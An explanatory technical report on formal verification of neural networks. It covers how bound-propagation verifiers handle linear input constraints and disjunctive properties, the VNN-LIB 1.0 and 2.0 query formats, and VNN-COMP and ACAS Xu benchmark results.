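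The upper bound on y also depends on the slope. The table shows this bound for three slopes, each with the best multiplier wherever the constraint is used.

| α | Box only | Constraint in the last step | Constraint in the last step and in the first ReLU's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Slopes of 0 and 0.5 give equally good bounds over the box, but with a slope of 0.5 no multiplier in the last step improves the bound. A verifier that fixes the slopes before adding the constraint can lose most of the constraint's benefit.

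Splitting on the first ReLU imposes the same constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, in the inactive half. After a split, the verifier immediately sets that ReLU to 0, but when the user gives the inequality as an input condition, the verifier has to work out what it implies for each neuron.

### Polytopes in current tools

Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN supports only box input domains. For any other region, they put a box around it and move the rest of the description into the condition to prove. The triangle would become the following property, for every x in the box:

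x₁ + x₂ > 0 **or** y < d.

This is logically equivalent to the original property, but the verifier now has two rows to combine. The first alternative cannot hold throughout a box that straddles the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the verifier has to split such boxes until the bound on y is low enough. In Ehlers's experiment with smooth noise, where neighbouring pixels could differ only slightly, each limit on a pair of pixels would add alternatives of this kind.

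The restriction applies more to the verifier's interface than to the underlying mathematics. The same tutorial describes the input domain for auto_LiRPA's bounds as typically a box or a polytope. auto_LiRPA's documentation also lists a method called INVPROP, which uses constraints on the outputs to tighten bounds, much as Planet used the specification to tighten its own. *Input-Output Specification*, in the documentation of the ModelVerification.jl toolbox, lists polytopes among the input sets that the toolbox's versions of CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN accept. But maximising a linear function over a general polytope is a linear program, so the closed formula no longer applies.

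Other tools represent sets differently. A star set contains the points formed by adding a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a centre, where the weights must satisfy a chosen list of linear inequalities. It can represent any bounded polytope exactly. A zonotope has the same form, but each weight varies independently between −1 and 1, so it is a box passed through one linear layer. The maximum of a linear function over it is therefore easy to compute, but it cannot represent shapes such as the triangle exactly. According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum and NNV use star sets, while CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes.

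### Clip-and-Verify

α,β-CROWN acquired a more general way to use linear constraints in 2025. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe two procedures, which they call relaxed and complete clipping.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box by computing how far each input can go when all the others take the values that leave it the most room. Under the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, for example, x₂ is at least −1, so x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂. The box shrinks to a quarter of its area, the first ReLU becomes inactive, and the upper bound on y in the earlier example falls from 2 to 0. For a single constraint, one pass finds the smallest box that contains every allowed input. Under x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, that box is the original one, so clipping changes nothing.

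Complete clipping uses the constraint directly to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. To find the largest input to the first ReLU when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it maximises

(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂)

over the box and looks for the β that makes the result smallest. This is β = 1, which gives 0, so the ReLU is inactive. In general, the result is a function of β made up of straight pieces, and its minimum is either at β = 0 or at a point where one input's coefficient becomes zero. Sorting these points is enough to find the exact answer. When there are several constraints, the procedure adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid range but not always the tightest one.

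Earlier versions of the verifier could have tightened the ranges of hidden neurons with β-CROWN, but Zhou and colleagues explain that this took too much computation because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Implementations therefore computed most ranges once at the start and kept them. Complete clipping is much faster than a linear programming solver. On one hard ACAS Xu query, it took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with a similar average error.

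The constraints come from neuron splits and from the final bound. Each split gives a linear constraint on the inputs through that neuron's linear bounds. The final bound gives the constraint a·x + b ≥ d, which any counterexample must satisfy, so any part of a box where a·x + b is below d needs no further work. Suppose the user asks whether y stays below 1.5 in the example. With α = 0, the linear function is at least 1.5 only where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so relaxed clipping can cut the box to the quarter in which both inputs are between 0 and 1.

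Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three competition benchmarks for which the verifier splits the input box. Two of these are lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys, which includes the database networks mentioned earlier. Times are totals for the properties the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with both procedures | Time without clipping | Time with relaxed clipping only | Time with both procedures |
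|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, the number of subproblems fell by 96%, but the running time fell by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but made the verifier much slower, because tightening so many ranges takes time. The number of proved properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

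On image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons, clipping combined with β-CROWN raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on a Tiny ImageNet benchmark. For these networks, the verifier tightens the bounds on only the neurons that seem most important. In a test on a smaller image classifier, tightening the bounds on every unstable neuron cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but roughly doubled the time per proof.

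The largest practical gain was on control problems. One task was to prove that a simulated quadrotor drone is stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days, and relaxed clipping alone did not help enough. With complete clipping, it finished in about 29 hours. Of these tests, this task is also the closest to verifying a user-defined region that isn't a box, because its region was the part of a box where an energy-like function of the state takes values in a narrow band.

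These results show that a bound-propagation verifier can use linear constraints on inputs efficiently. They are weaker evidence about user-written polytopes, because the constraints in the experiments came from the verifier's own splits and bounds. For the triangle, a counterexample to the rewritten property must make the first alternative false, so it must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Clipping could then use this constraint in the same way as those in the experiments, even though the box that replaced the triangle as the input region omits it.

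## The VNN-LIB format and what it can say

Even if a verifier's algorithm can use a constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the user still has to get the constraint into the query file. Most query files are in VNN-LIB, which borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose SMT solvers. In that syntax the constraint takes one line:

`(assert (<= (+ X_0 X_1) 0.0))`

For years, VNN-LIB had no exact definition, so what a user could state depended on the tool that read the file. Version 2.0 has an exact definition and covers many more kinds of query, though it still leaves out some things that SMT-LIB allows.

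### Version 1.0

VNN-COMP adopted a preliminary form of the format in 2021, and Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, later described it as a standard. A verification task consists of two files. One contains the network in ONNX, an open format for trained models. The other contains constraints on the network's inputs, whose names start with X, and on its outputs, whose names start with Y. If Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 are the scores of classes A, B and C, the query for the small classifier looks like this:

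```
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

All the assertions must be true at the same time. The first four describe the box, and the last one is true when class B or class C reaches class A's score.

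Demarchi and colleagues define a property as the claim that every input in a set Π gives an output in a set Σ. Π and Σ can each be a union of several bounded sets, so the definition allows disjunctions over both the inputs and the outputs. They also mention a broader definition, in which a property is a first-order formula over the outputs of every layer, but their notation has names only for the inputs and outputs of the whole network.

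The standard also restricts networks to 21 ONNX operators and leaves recurrent and residual networks (which add a layer's input back to its output) for later versions. The competition did not keep to these limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, its image classifiers include residual networks, and its power-grid networks compute sines and cosines.

The larger gap was that version 1.0 had no formal grammar. SMT-LIB is a big language with quantifiers, user-defined functions and many theories, and version 1.0 did not specify exactly which parts of it a VNN-LIB file could contain. Researchers disagree even about whether version 1.0 allowed linear arithmetic. Roy and colleagues write that it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, including addition and multiplication, while Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. The designers of LinearizeNN,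 a competition benchmark, also blamed a VNN-LIB limitation when they changed their network to state a condition that relates outputs to inputs. The most likely explanation is that the syntax borrowed from SMT-LIB allowed sums, but users could not count on tools to accept them.

### Safe outputs or unsafe outputs

Version 1.0 had no formal semantics either, and people read the same file in opposite ways. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a network for adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance to it, and its output y₀ is an acceleration. They write the output condition as −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1, which describes the safe outputs.

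In VNN-COMP, by contrast, a specification describes counterexamples, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. Under that rule, the cruise-control file asks for an input that produces a safe acceleration. Any network that works at all has such an input, so a verifier would report a violation. For the competition, the output condition would have to be

`(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))`

The confusion continued after the format's early days. *TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a tool that converts VNN-LIB files into a faster binary format, describes an output condition as something that must hold for all inputs. The tool may still work correctly in a competition verifier, since it only stores the constraints and the verifier interprets them.

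### Disjunctions in competition files

Under both the 2025 and 2026 VNN-COMP rules, specifications consist of "disjunctions over conjunctions in both pre- and post-conditions". A precondition restricts the inputs and a postcondition restricts the outputs, so a single file can list several input boxes and several unsafe sets.

These disjunctions were common in practice, appearing in roughly two in five of the VNN-COMP 2024 files that *TorchVNNLIB* sorts by structure. The competition had more than 1,000 properties in 23 benchmarks. About 58% of the files had a plain list of input bounds and output constraints, and another 24% had an "or" in the output condition. Three more patterns brought the total to about 97%: an "or" over input regions, an "or" on both sides, and an "or" whose alternatives each combine an input region with its own output condition.

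Neither the format nor the competition ever excluded disjunctions. The rules do not mention conditions that link an input to an output, such as the one for the car in a crosswind, and these do not fit neatly into a scheme with separate parts for inputs and outputs.

### What parsers accepted

Without a common grammar, each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools accepted subtly different syntax, and Roy and colleagues call the resulting variants mutually incompatible.

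Variable names can be ambiguous for arrays with several dimensions, such as images. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations for these arrays. In the matrix notation, which they recommend, `X_0-1` is the element in row 0 and column 1. The unrolled notation gives each element a single number. They call this numbering row-major, meaning that it runs along each row before starting the next, but their formula runs down the columns. In an array with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0 and column 1 is `X_1` according to the text and `X_2` according to the formula. If one tool follows the text and another follows the formula, they will apply the same bounds to different pixels.

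*TorchVNNLIB* reads simple files quickly using patterns that match names such as `X_0`, but not `X_0-1` or `X0`, the style that Roy and colleagues use in their example of a version 1.0 query. It uses a slower, general parser for files that don't fit the patterns, and its developer reports that the patterns and parser together handled every property from the 2024 competition.

A tool must be able to store a constraint as well as parse it. The converter stores the input region as a lower and an upper bound for each input, and the output condition as rows of coefficients for the outputs. Its developer describes this as the form that verification tools expect. It also suits linear bound propagation best, but it can't represent an input constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, or a condition that combines inputs with outputs. A user can therefore write a constraint in valid SMT-LIB syntax that a general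 parser can read but the converter can't pass to the algorithm.

SobolBox avoids the parsing problem by using the SMT solver Z3 to extract input bounds from the file and to check the estimated output ranges against the property. Z3 parses SMT-LIB syntax reliably, but SobolBox's search also starts from a list of input bounds.

### Declarations in version 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A query now starts with its version number, then declares one or more networks, and then lists its assertions. After the version line, the query for the small classifier becomes:

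```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The numbers in the declarations give the array sizes, and `X[0]` is the first element of X. The user can choose any names for the network and its variables. When calling the solver, the user specifies which ONNX file belongs to f, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by order. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that users would not have to rewrite a query whenever re-exporting the model changes its internal names.

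A network can have several inputs and outputs. For example, it might take an image and a list of facts about the image, and return both a box around an object and a score for each class.

A query can also constrain values inside the network. Suppose the ONNX file of the small classifier calls the values before the ReLUs "pre_relu". The user can then add a line between the input and output declarations,

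`(declare-hidden Z real [2] "pre_relu")`

and restrict the search to inputs for which the first neuron is inactive:

`(assert (<= Z[0] 0.0))`

Users can refer to hidden layers in a query file, which previously required access to an internal table like Reluplex's. But hidden-layer declarations depend on the names in the ONNX file, so exporting the model again can break a query that contains one.

Several declarations can refer to the same network. The following query looks for a violation of monotonicity, meaning a pair of inputs for which the output falls although no input does:

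```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= X[1] U[1])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

A real query would also have bounds on the inputs. The `equal-to` line means f and g are the same model file, so two different files that compute the same function would not qualify. The `isomorphic-to` declaration is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect solvers to run much faster when they use these declarations to transfer bounds from one network to the other, but they report no measurements.

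### Numeric types

In the version 1.0 example, every variable has type `Real`, whatever arithmetic the network uses when it runs. Version 2.0 lets the user choose one of ONNX's numeric types for each array, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers or `int32` for 32-bit integers. The solver's result must then be correct for the network as it runs with those types.

Many solvers can't do that because they reason about real numbers. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare all of them non-compliant, so the standard also has a type called `real`. Anyone who uses it in a query lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that rounding errors may make the answer wrong for the deployed network. A query that uses `real` has to use it for every array.

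Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not convert between types, even from 16-bit to 32-bit floating-point numbers. This makes it hard to compare a network with its quantised version, which is stored in a less precise format to save memory or time. `isomorphic-to` allows the two networks to have different numeric types. But if their outputs have different types, an assertion can't compare them, so the user can't directly ask whether the outputs ever differ by more than 0.1. Declaring everything as `real` makes the comparison legal but loses the guarantee about finite-precision arithmetic, which is often the reason for checking a quantised network.

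### Formal semantics

Version 2.0 settles the disagreement about safe and unsafe outputs. The verifier checks whether there are inputs for which all the assertions are true, so to prove a property, the user has to write its negation, as in VNN-COMP.

Defining what the network computes is harder, because the network is in a separate ONNX file and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by defining VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", which lists what a model format has to provide, including its numeric types, a way to refer to intermediate values and the function that each model computes. A new version of ONNX then needs a new network theory, but VNN-LIB can stay the same.

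They also wrote the complete definition in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant, which checks that the syntax, type rules and semantics fit together. This gives researchers a precise statement to prove about a verifier, though it doesn't show that any particular verifier follows the standard. The meaning of a query is only as exact as the meaning of the ONNX model, which still depends on informal documentation.

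### What version 2.0 still cannot express

An assertion in version 2.0 can use "and", "or", six comparisons (<, ≤, >, ≥, = and ≠), addition, subtraction and multiplication. It can't use "not", but for real numbers the user can express negation by replacing each comparison with its opposite (< with ≥, for example) and swapping "and" with "or".

Other omissions matter more. The grammar has no quantifiers, so users can only ask whether suitable inputs exist. They can't ask, for example, whether one input has a value that is safe for every value of the others. Every variable must be an input, an output or a hidden value of a declared network, so users can't introduce extra unknowns. The grammar also lacks division and functions such as sine and the exponential, so the power-grid benchmark would still have to compute its sines and cosines inside the network.

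A query also can't refer to a whole array. Roy and colleagues require an index for every dimension, so the user has to constrain each element separately. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a box needs 301,056 inequalities, two for each of the 150,528 values. This makes files long but doesn't restrict what users can express.

In one respect, version 2.0 goes beyond linear real arithmetic. Its grammar lets the user multiply variables by each other, so a query can restrict two inputs to a disc, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly:

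`(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))`

A verifier can follow the standard without supporting all of its features. Roy and colleagues mention that developers moving to version 2.0 do not have to add support for nonlinear arithmetic, hidden layers or multiple networks.

To make such gaps visible, the standard defines logics and theories that describe subsets of the language. The idea comes from SMT-LIB, where, for example, QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. Version 2.0 also defines a common command-line interface through which a verifier can report what it supports, such as queries about a single network. Other software can then check in advance whether a verifier will accept a query.

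The standard comes with parsers for C++, Python and Julia, so teams no longer need to write their own. Daggitt reports that these parsers were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. An OCaml parser was also available by the 2026 competition.

### Adoption in VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 used both versions of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks, 24 in the regular track and six in the extended track. All the regular benchmarks and two of the extended ones came in both versions. The other four, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, came only in version 2.0.

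The regular track therefore tested whether tools could read the new syntax more than whether they could handle new kinds of query. The old format could already express any property that had an equivalent version 1.0 file, and tools could fall back on that file, so a team could win the track without supporting any of the new features.

The four benchmarks without a version 1.0 file are better evidence, but the competition report doesn't describe them, so we have to infer their features from their names. The table shows how many instances the three leading tools proved, followed by how many they refuted with a counterexample. Each benchmark has 50 instances.

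| Benchmark | Feature suggested by the name | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | Other tools with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 | Products of variables | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 | n2v 23 / 16, NNV 18 / 1 |
| isomorphic_acasxu_2026 | Networks with the same structure | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 | CORA 28 / 4 |
| monotonic_acasxu_2026 | Two runs of one network | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | NNV 0 / 50, CORA 0 / 47 |
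| smart_turn_multimodal_2026 | Several inputs | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | none | none |

Six tools, including n2v (a Python successor to NNV), solved instances of at least one of these benchmarks. PyRAT's developers confirm that they added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and more complex properties. Agate could also read version 2.0 files, while SobolBox accepted only version 1.0.

Five tools solved instances of the cruise-control benchmark, so if the names are a fair guide, products of variables were less of an obstacle than the caution in the standard suggests. The results for monotonicity and multiple inputs give little evidence of what the tools can prove, because every solved instance had a counterexample. A tool can find a counterexample by running the network on well-chosen inputs, without computing bounds for the new kind of query.

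The cruise-control results also show why exact semantics matter. α,β-CROWN reported 16 of the 50 instances as violated and the other 34 as verified, but vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. The tools must therefore have given opposite answers on at least one instance, yet none of them lost points.

The likely reason is a new rule about rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints, so an unsatisfiable query could be counted as satisfiable. In 2026, a counterexample's inputs had to meet the constraints exactly. If its outputs met them only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that had reported a proof.

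The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027. Their 2026 report records no benchmark that constrains hidden layers, and none of the four names suggests one.

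## Disjunctions in input and output conditions

VNN-LIB accepts an "or" in both input and output conditions, but how hard the problem is to verify depends on whether the "or" is in the query or in the safe condition. An "or" in the query splits the problem into separate, simpler queries. An "or" in the safe condition becomes an "and" in the query, and bounding each output row separately may then not be enough to prove safety.

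### Which "or" divides a query

A verifier can prove "for every x, A(x) and B(x)" by proving "A(x) for every x" and "B(x) for every x" separately, because the two together are equivalent to the original claim. Classifier robustness has this form, with one row per rival class. A verifier can prove the easy rows with plain bound propagation and use branch and bound only for the rest, as with classes C and B in the small classifier.

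The claim "for every x, A(x) or B(x)" can't be split into separate claims about A and B. Every whole number is even or odd, but it doesn't follow that they are all even or all odd. A counterexample has to violate A and B at the same input, so the query is "not A(x) and not B(x)". Proving that A holds for every x would be enough, as would proving that B does, but often neither is true.

Disjunctive conditions are common because every "if … then" condition is one. "If the state is in this region, it is safe" means "the state is outside this region, or it is safe". When a box replaced the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 as the input region, the triangle constraint turned into such a condition. Li and colleagues treat many stability and safety conditions for control systems in the same way. In the competition benchmark LSNC-ReLU, each query concerns a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is an energy-like function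 of the system's state. A counterexample must lie in the ring and violate the stability condition.

### Two examples

Two tiny networks show what can go wrong. Both have one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The outputs are unsafe when

y₁ ≥ 0.1 **and** y₂ ≥ 0.1,

so the property is that y₁ < 0.1 or y₂ < 0.1 for every x.

The first network computes y₁ = x and y₂ = −x. The property holds because the outputs can't both be positive. But y₁ reaches 1 at x = 1 and y₂ reaches 1 at x = −1. Both upper bounds are exact and far above 0.1, so neither row proves the property over the whole interval.

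A verifier can do better by combining the rows with multipliers. At a counterexample, y₁ − 0.1 and y₂ − 0.1 are both non-negative, so for any γ₁, γ₂ ≥ 0,

γ₁(y₁ − 0.1) + γ₂(y₂ − 0.1) ≥ 0.

If the left-hand side is negative throughout the region, there is no counterexample. With both multipliers equal to 0.5, the outputs contribute 0.5x − 0.5x = 0 and the left-hand side is −0.1 everywhere, so a single bound proves the property. The multiplier for the triangle constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 worked the same way, because every counterexample had to satisfy that constraint too.

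The second network computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). The property again holds because at least one output is always 0, but this time no multipliers can prove it. If the multipliers add up to 1, the weighted sum of the outputs is γ₁ at x = 1 and γ₂ at x = −1. At least one of these values is 0.5 or more, but the maximum of the weighted sum must be below 0.1 for the proof to succeed.

The outputs of the second network form an L, running from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (0, 1). Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is the triangle with these three points as corners. It includes (0.5, 0.5), which is unsafe, although the network never produces it. Any weighted sum of the outputs has the same maximum over the hull as over the L, so bounds on weighted sums can't exclude this point. With exact bounds, suitable multipliers exist if and only if the convex hull of the outputs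 doesn't intersect the unsafe set. The outputs of the first network lie on a straight line, which is its own convex hull and contains no unsafe points.

Splitting the interval at x = 0 proves the property in the second example, because y₁ is 0 on the left half and y₂ is 0 on the right half. The same split proves it for the first network without multipliers.

### Splitting until one row is enough

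Li and colleagues describe a method for α,β-CROWN that relies on splitting. The verifier writes each alternative of a safe "or" as a quantity that should be positive and computes lower bounds for all of them together. It can discard a box once any of these bounds is positive. If none is, it splits the box and tries again, and different boxes can satisfy different alternatives. For a safe "and", the verifier instead lists each condition as a separate open problem, and it has proved the property only when the list is empty.

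A safe "and" and a safe "or" also need different rules for when to stop tuning a bound. One stopping rule in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* checks the minimum bound over all rows, so tuning continues until every row passes. This suits a safe "and" whose rows share a batch. For a safe "or", tuning would continue even after one row had passed, which is enough to prove the property.

If at least one alternative holds strictly at every input, splitting the input box eventually succeeds, because the bounds become accurate as the boxes shrink, but it can take many boxes. For example, let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the property be that y₁ ≤ 0.1 or y₂ ≤ 0.1. One of the two inequalities is enough for any box where x₁ + x₂ keeps the same sign, but boxes that straddle the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 can be verified this way only once they are small. A verifier that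 always halves a longest side needs 62 boxes, even with exact bounds, and 510 if the threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Combining the two inequalities with equal multipliers proves both versions without any split, because y₁ + y₂ is always 0.

A conjunction of two output rows is enough for the worst-case difficulty that Katz and colleagues proved, because it can encode Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, does this by turning random Boolean formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The first condition represents the formula, and the second rejects inputs that are not all 0 or 1.

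### Output constraints inside the bounds

Ordinary bound propagation computes the ranges of hidden neurons from the input box alone and looks at the output condition only at the end. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which uses the output condition for the hidden neurons too. They write the unsafe set as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, a list of linear inequalities that every counterexample must satisfy. For a hidden value z and any multipliers γ ≥ 0, the minimum of

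z + γ·(Hf(x) + d)

over the box is a lower bound on z at every counterexample, since the added term is never positive there. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary bound. The verifier tunes γ by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the ReLU relaxations.

The range of each neuron now depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single pass through the network is not enough. Kotha and colleagues start with ranges from a method that needs little computation. They then repeatedly recompute the ranges from the last hidden layer back to the input, using the tightest ones found so far.

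This repetition can prove the second example without splitting. Suppose the verifier knows that x lies between −r and r, where r is initially 1. The upper lines of the relaxation give

y₁ ≤ (r + x)/2 and y₂ ≤ (r − x)/2.

A counterexample must have y₂ ≥ 0.1, so x can be at most r − 0.2. It must also have y₁ ≥ 0.1, so x must be at least −(r − 0.2). Each round therefore reduces r by 0.2. After five rounds only x = 0 remains, which is safe because both outputs are 0 there.

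No weighted sum of the final outputs over the original interval could prove this property. INVPROP succeeds because narrower ranges give tighter relaxations, which narrow the ranges further. But splitting is still better here if the unsafe threshold is very low. With a threshold of 0.001, each round reduces r by only 0.002, so the proof takes 500 rounds instead of one split. In larger networks, the ranges can also stop shrinking before the verifier has a proof. Kotha and colleagues therefore combine INVPROP with branch and bound.

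INVPROP helps most when the output condition narrows down the inputs much more than the input box does. In one experiment, the task was to find all states from which a simple controlled system would be inside an obstacle up to ten steps later. The obstacle is a box, so the output condition is a conjunction of four inequalities. At ten steps, INVPROP took about 18 seconds and produced a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method for the task, took about 43 seconds and produced a region about 4,000 times as large as the true one.

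The benefit is smaller for ordinary robustness properties, where an input is a counterexample if any rival class scores higher than the correct one. The rival that does so can differ between counterexamples, so the verifier can use the constraint for a rival only while it checks that rival. Kotha and colleagues tested four handwritten-digit classifiers on 50 images each. α,β-CROWN proved 149 of the 200 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. If the verifier tightens every layer, the extra work grows with the square of the network's depth, while the work of ordinary bound propagation grows linearly in their setting.

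Later methods use the same constraints to shrink the input region. *PREMAP* (2024) computes a linear bound for each output constraint in a conjunction. Together these bounds define a polytope that approximates the set of inputs that produce the chosen outputs. If the verifier uses upper bounds on the rows of an unsafe set, the polytope contains every counterexample, so an empty polytope proves the property. In the first example, the two constraints are x ≥ 0.1 and −x ≥ 0.1, which no x satisfies.

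Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, shrinks the input box with such constraints. In the second example, relaxed clipping produces the same sequence of intervals as INVPROP. Clipping with several rows at once is sound only if a counterexample must violate all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe joint clipping for output conditions of the form f₁(x) ≥ 0 **and** f₂(x) ≥ 0, where each fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is something to prove. Taken literally, this would be unsound. Suppose f₁(x) = x + 0.5 and f₂(x) = 0.5 − x for x between −1 and 1. Inputs below −0.5 violate the first condition and inputs above 0.5 violate the second, but no input violates both, so joint clipping would leave an empty region and the verifier would "prove" a false property. This may only be loose wording, since a verifier that keeps a separate subproblem for each row, as Li and colleagues describe, avoids the error.

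### The ACAS Xu properties

Disjunctive safe conditions are not rare in the benchmarks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The table shows what the verifier has to rule out for each property and how many instances VNN-COMP includes. MathWorks reverses the signs of the scores, but the table keeps the signs of the original networks, where the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

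| Property | Requirement | Query | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | One row | 45 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | One conjunction of four rows | 45 |
| 3 and 4 | "Clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | One conjunction of four rows each | 90 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | One particular advisory is the best | An "or" of four single rows each | 4 |
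| 7 | Neither "strong left" nor "strong right" is the best | An "or" of two conjunctions of four rows | 1 |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" is the best | An "or" of three conjunctions of two rows | 1 |

Properties 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 have an "or" in the safe condition. They make up 137 of the benchmark's 186 instances.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the maximal score when the intruder is distant and much slower. At every input in this region, at least one of the other four advisories must score higher, but which one can vary. It could be "strong left" in one part of the region and "weak right" in another. A counterexample is an input in the region at which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as all four others.

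Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", so at least one other advisory must have a lower score. The query has the same structure as the one for property 2, with the inequalities reversed.

The networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box is practical. MathWorks splits the box repeatedly and proves property 3 for 42 of the 45 networks, finding counterexamples for the other three. It proves property 2 for four networks, finds counterexamples for 39, and reaches its search limit on the other two.

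The function that MathWorks uses for these proofs is more restrictive than the row test in α,β-CROWN because it checks whether the network chooses the same class throughout a box. For property 8, a box on the boundary between "clear of conflict" and "weak left" would never pass, however small, although both advisories are permitted. MathWorks therefore adds layers that merge the permitted advisories into one output and the forbidden ones into another. The row test can pass at that boundary without these layers. To rule out "strong left", for example, it only requires one of the two permitted advisories to score lower than "strong left" throughout the box, and near the boundary both may do so.

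### At least one detection

The YOLO benchmark tests a disjunctive safe condition on a much larger network, a modified version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a smaller backbone than the original. The input is a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The network divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and proposes five bounding boxes per cell, 845 in total. For each box, it outputs a position, a confidence score and a classification.

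According to Kaulen and colleagues, a property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one bounding box still detects the same object with enough confidence. The box may differ from one version of the image to another. A counterexample is an allowed version of the image on which all the relevant detections fail.

Kotha and colleagues chose this benchmark for INVPROP because its counterexamples satisfy a conjunction of output constraints. The network they tested had 167,000 neurons. Of the 464 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 348 in under four seconds each, without tightening the range of any hidden neuron. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes and timed out on 68. With INVPROP on the last two hidden layers, it proved six of those 68 and solved almost all the others faster.

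The verifier could therefore solve most of these instances despite the disjunction. It is unclear whether the disjunction caused the 62 remaining timeouts, since a network of this size can be hard to verify even with one output row. The results show that output constraints can help on a network with thousands of inputs, where repeatedly splitting the input box is rarely practical.

### Unions of input boxes

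An "or" in the input condition always splits the query. A property that must hold for every x in B₁ or B₂ is equivalent to two properties, one for each box. This is true even if the boxes overlap, although the verifier may then do some work twice.

Property 6 of ACAS Xu, for example, applies when the angle to the intruder is between −π and −0.7 or between 0.7 and π, which excludes intruders roughly straight ahead. This gives two input boxes. The network must advise "clear of conflict" in both, so the verifier has to compare that advisory with the four others in each box, which makes eight simple queries.

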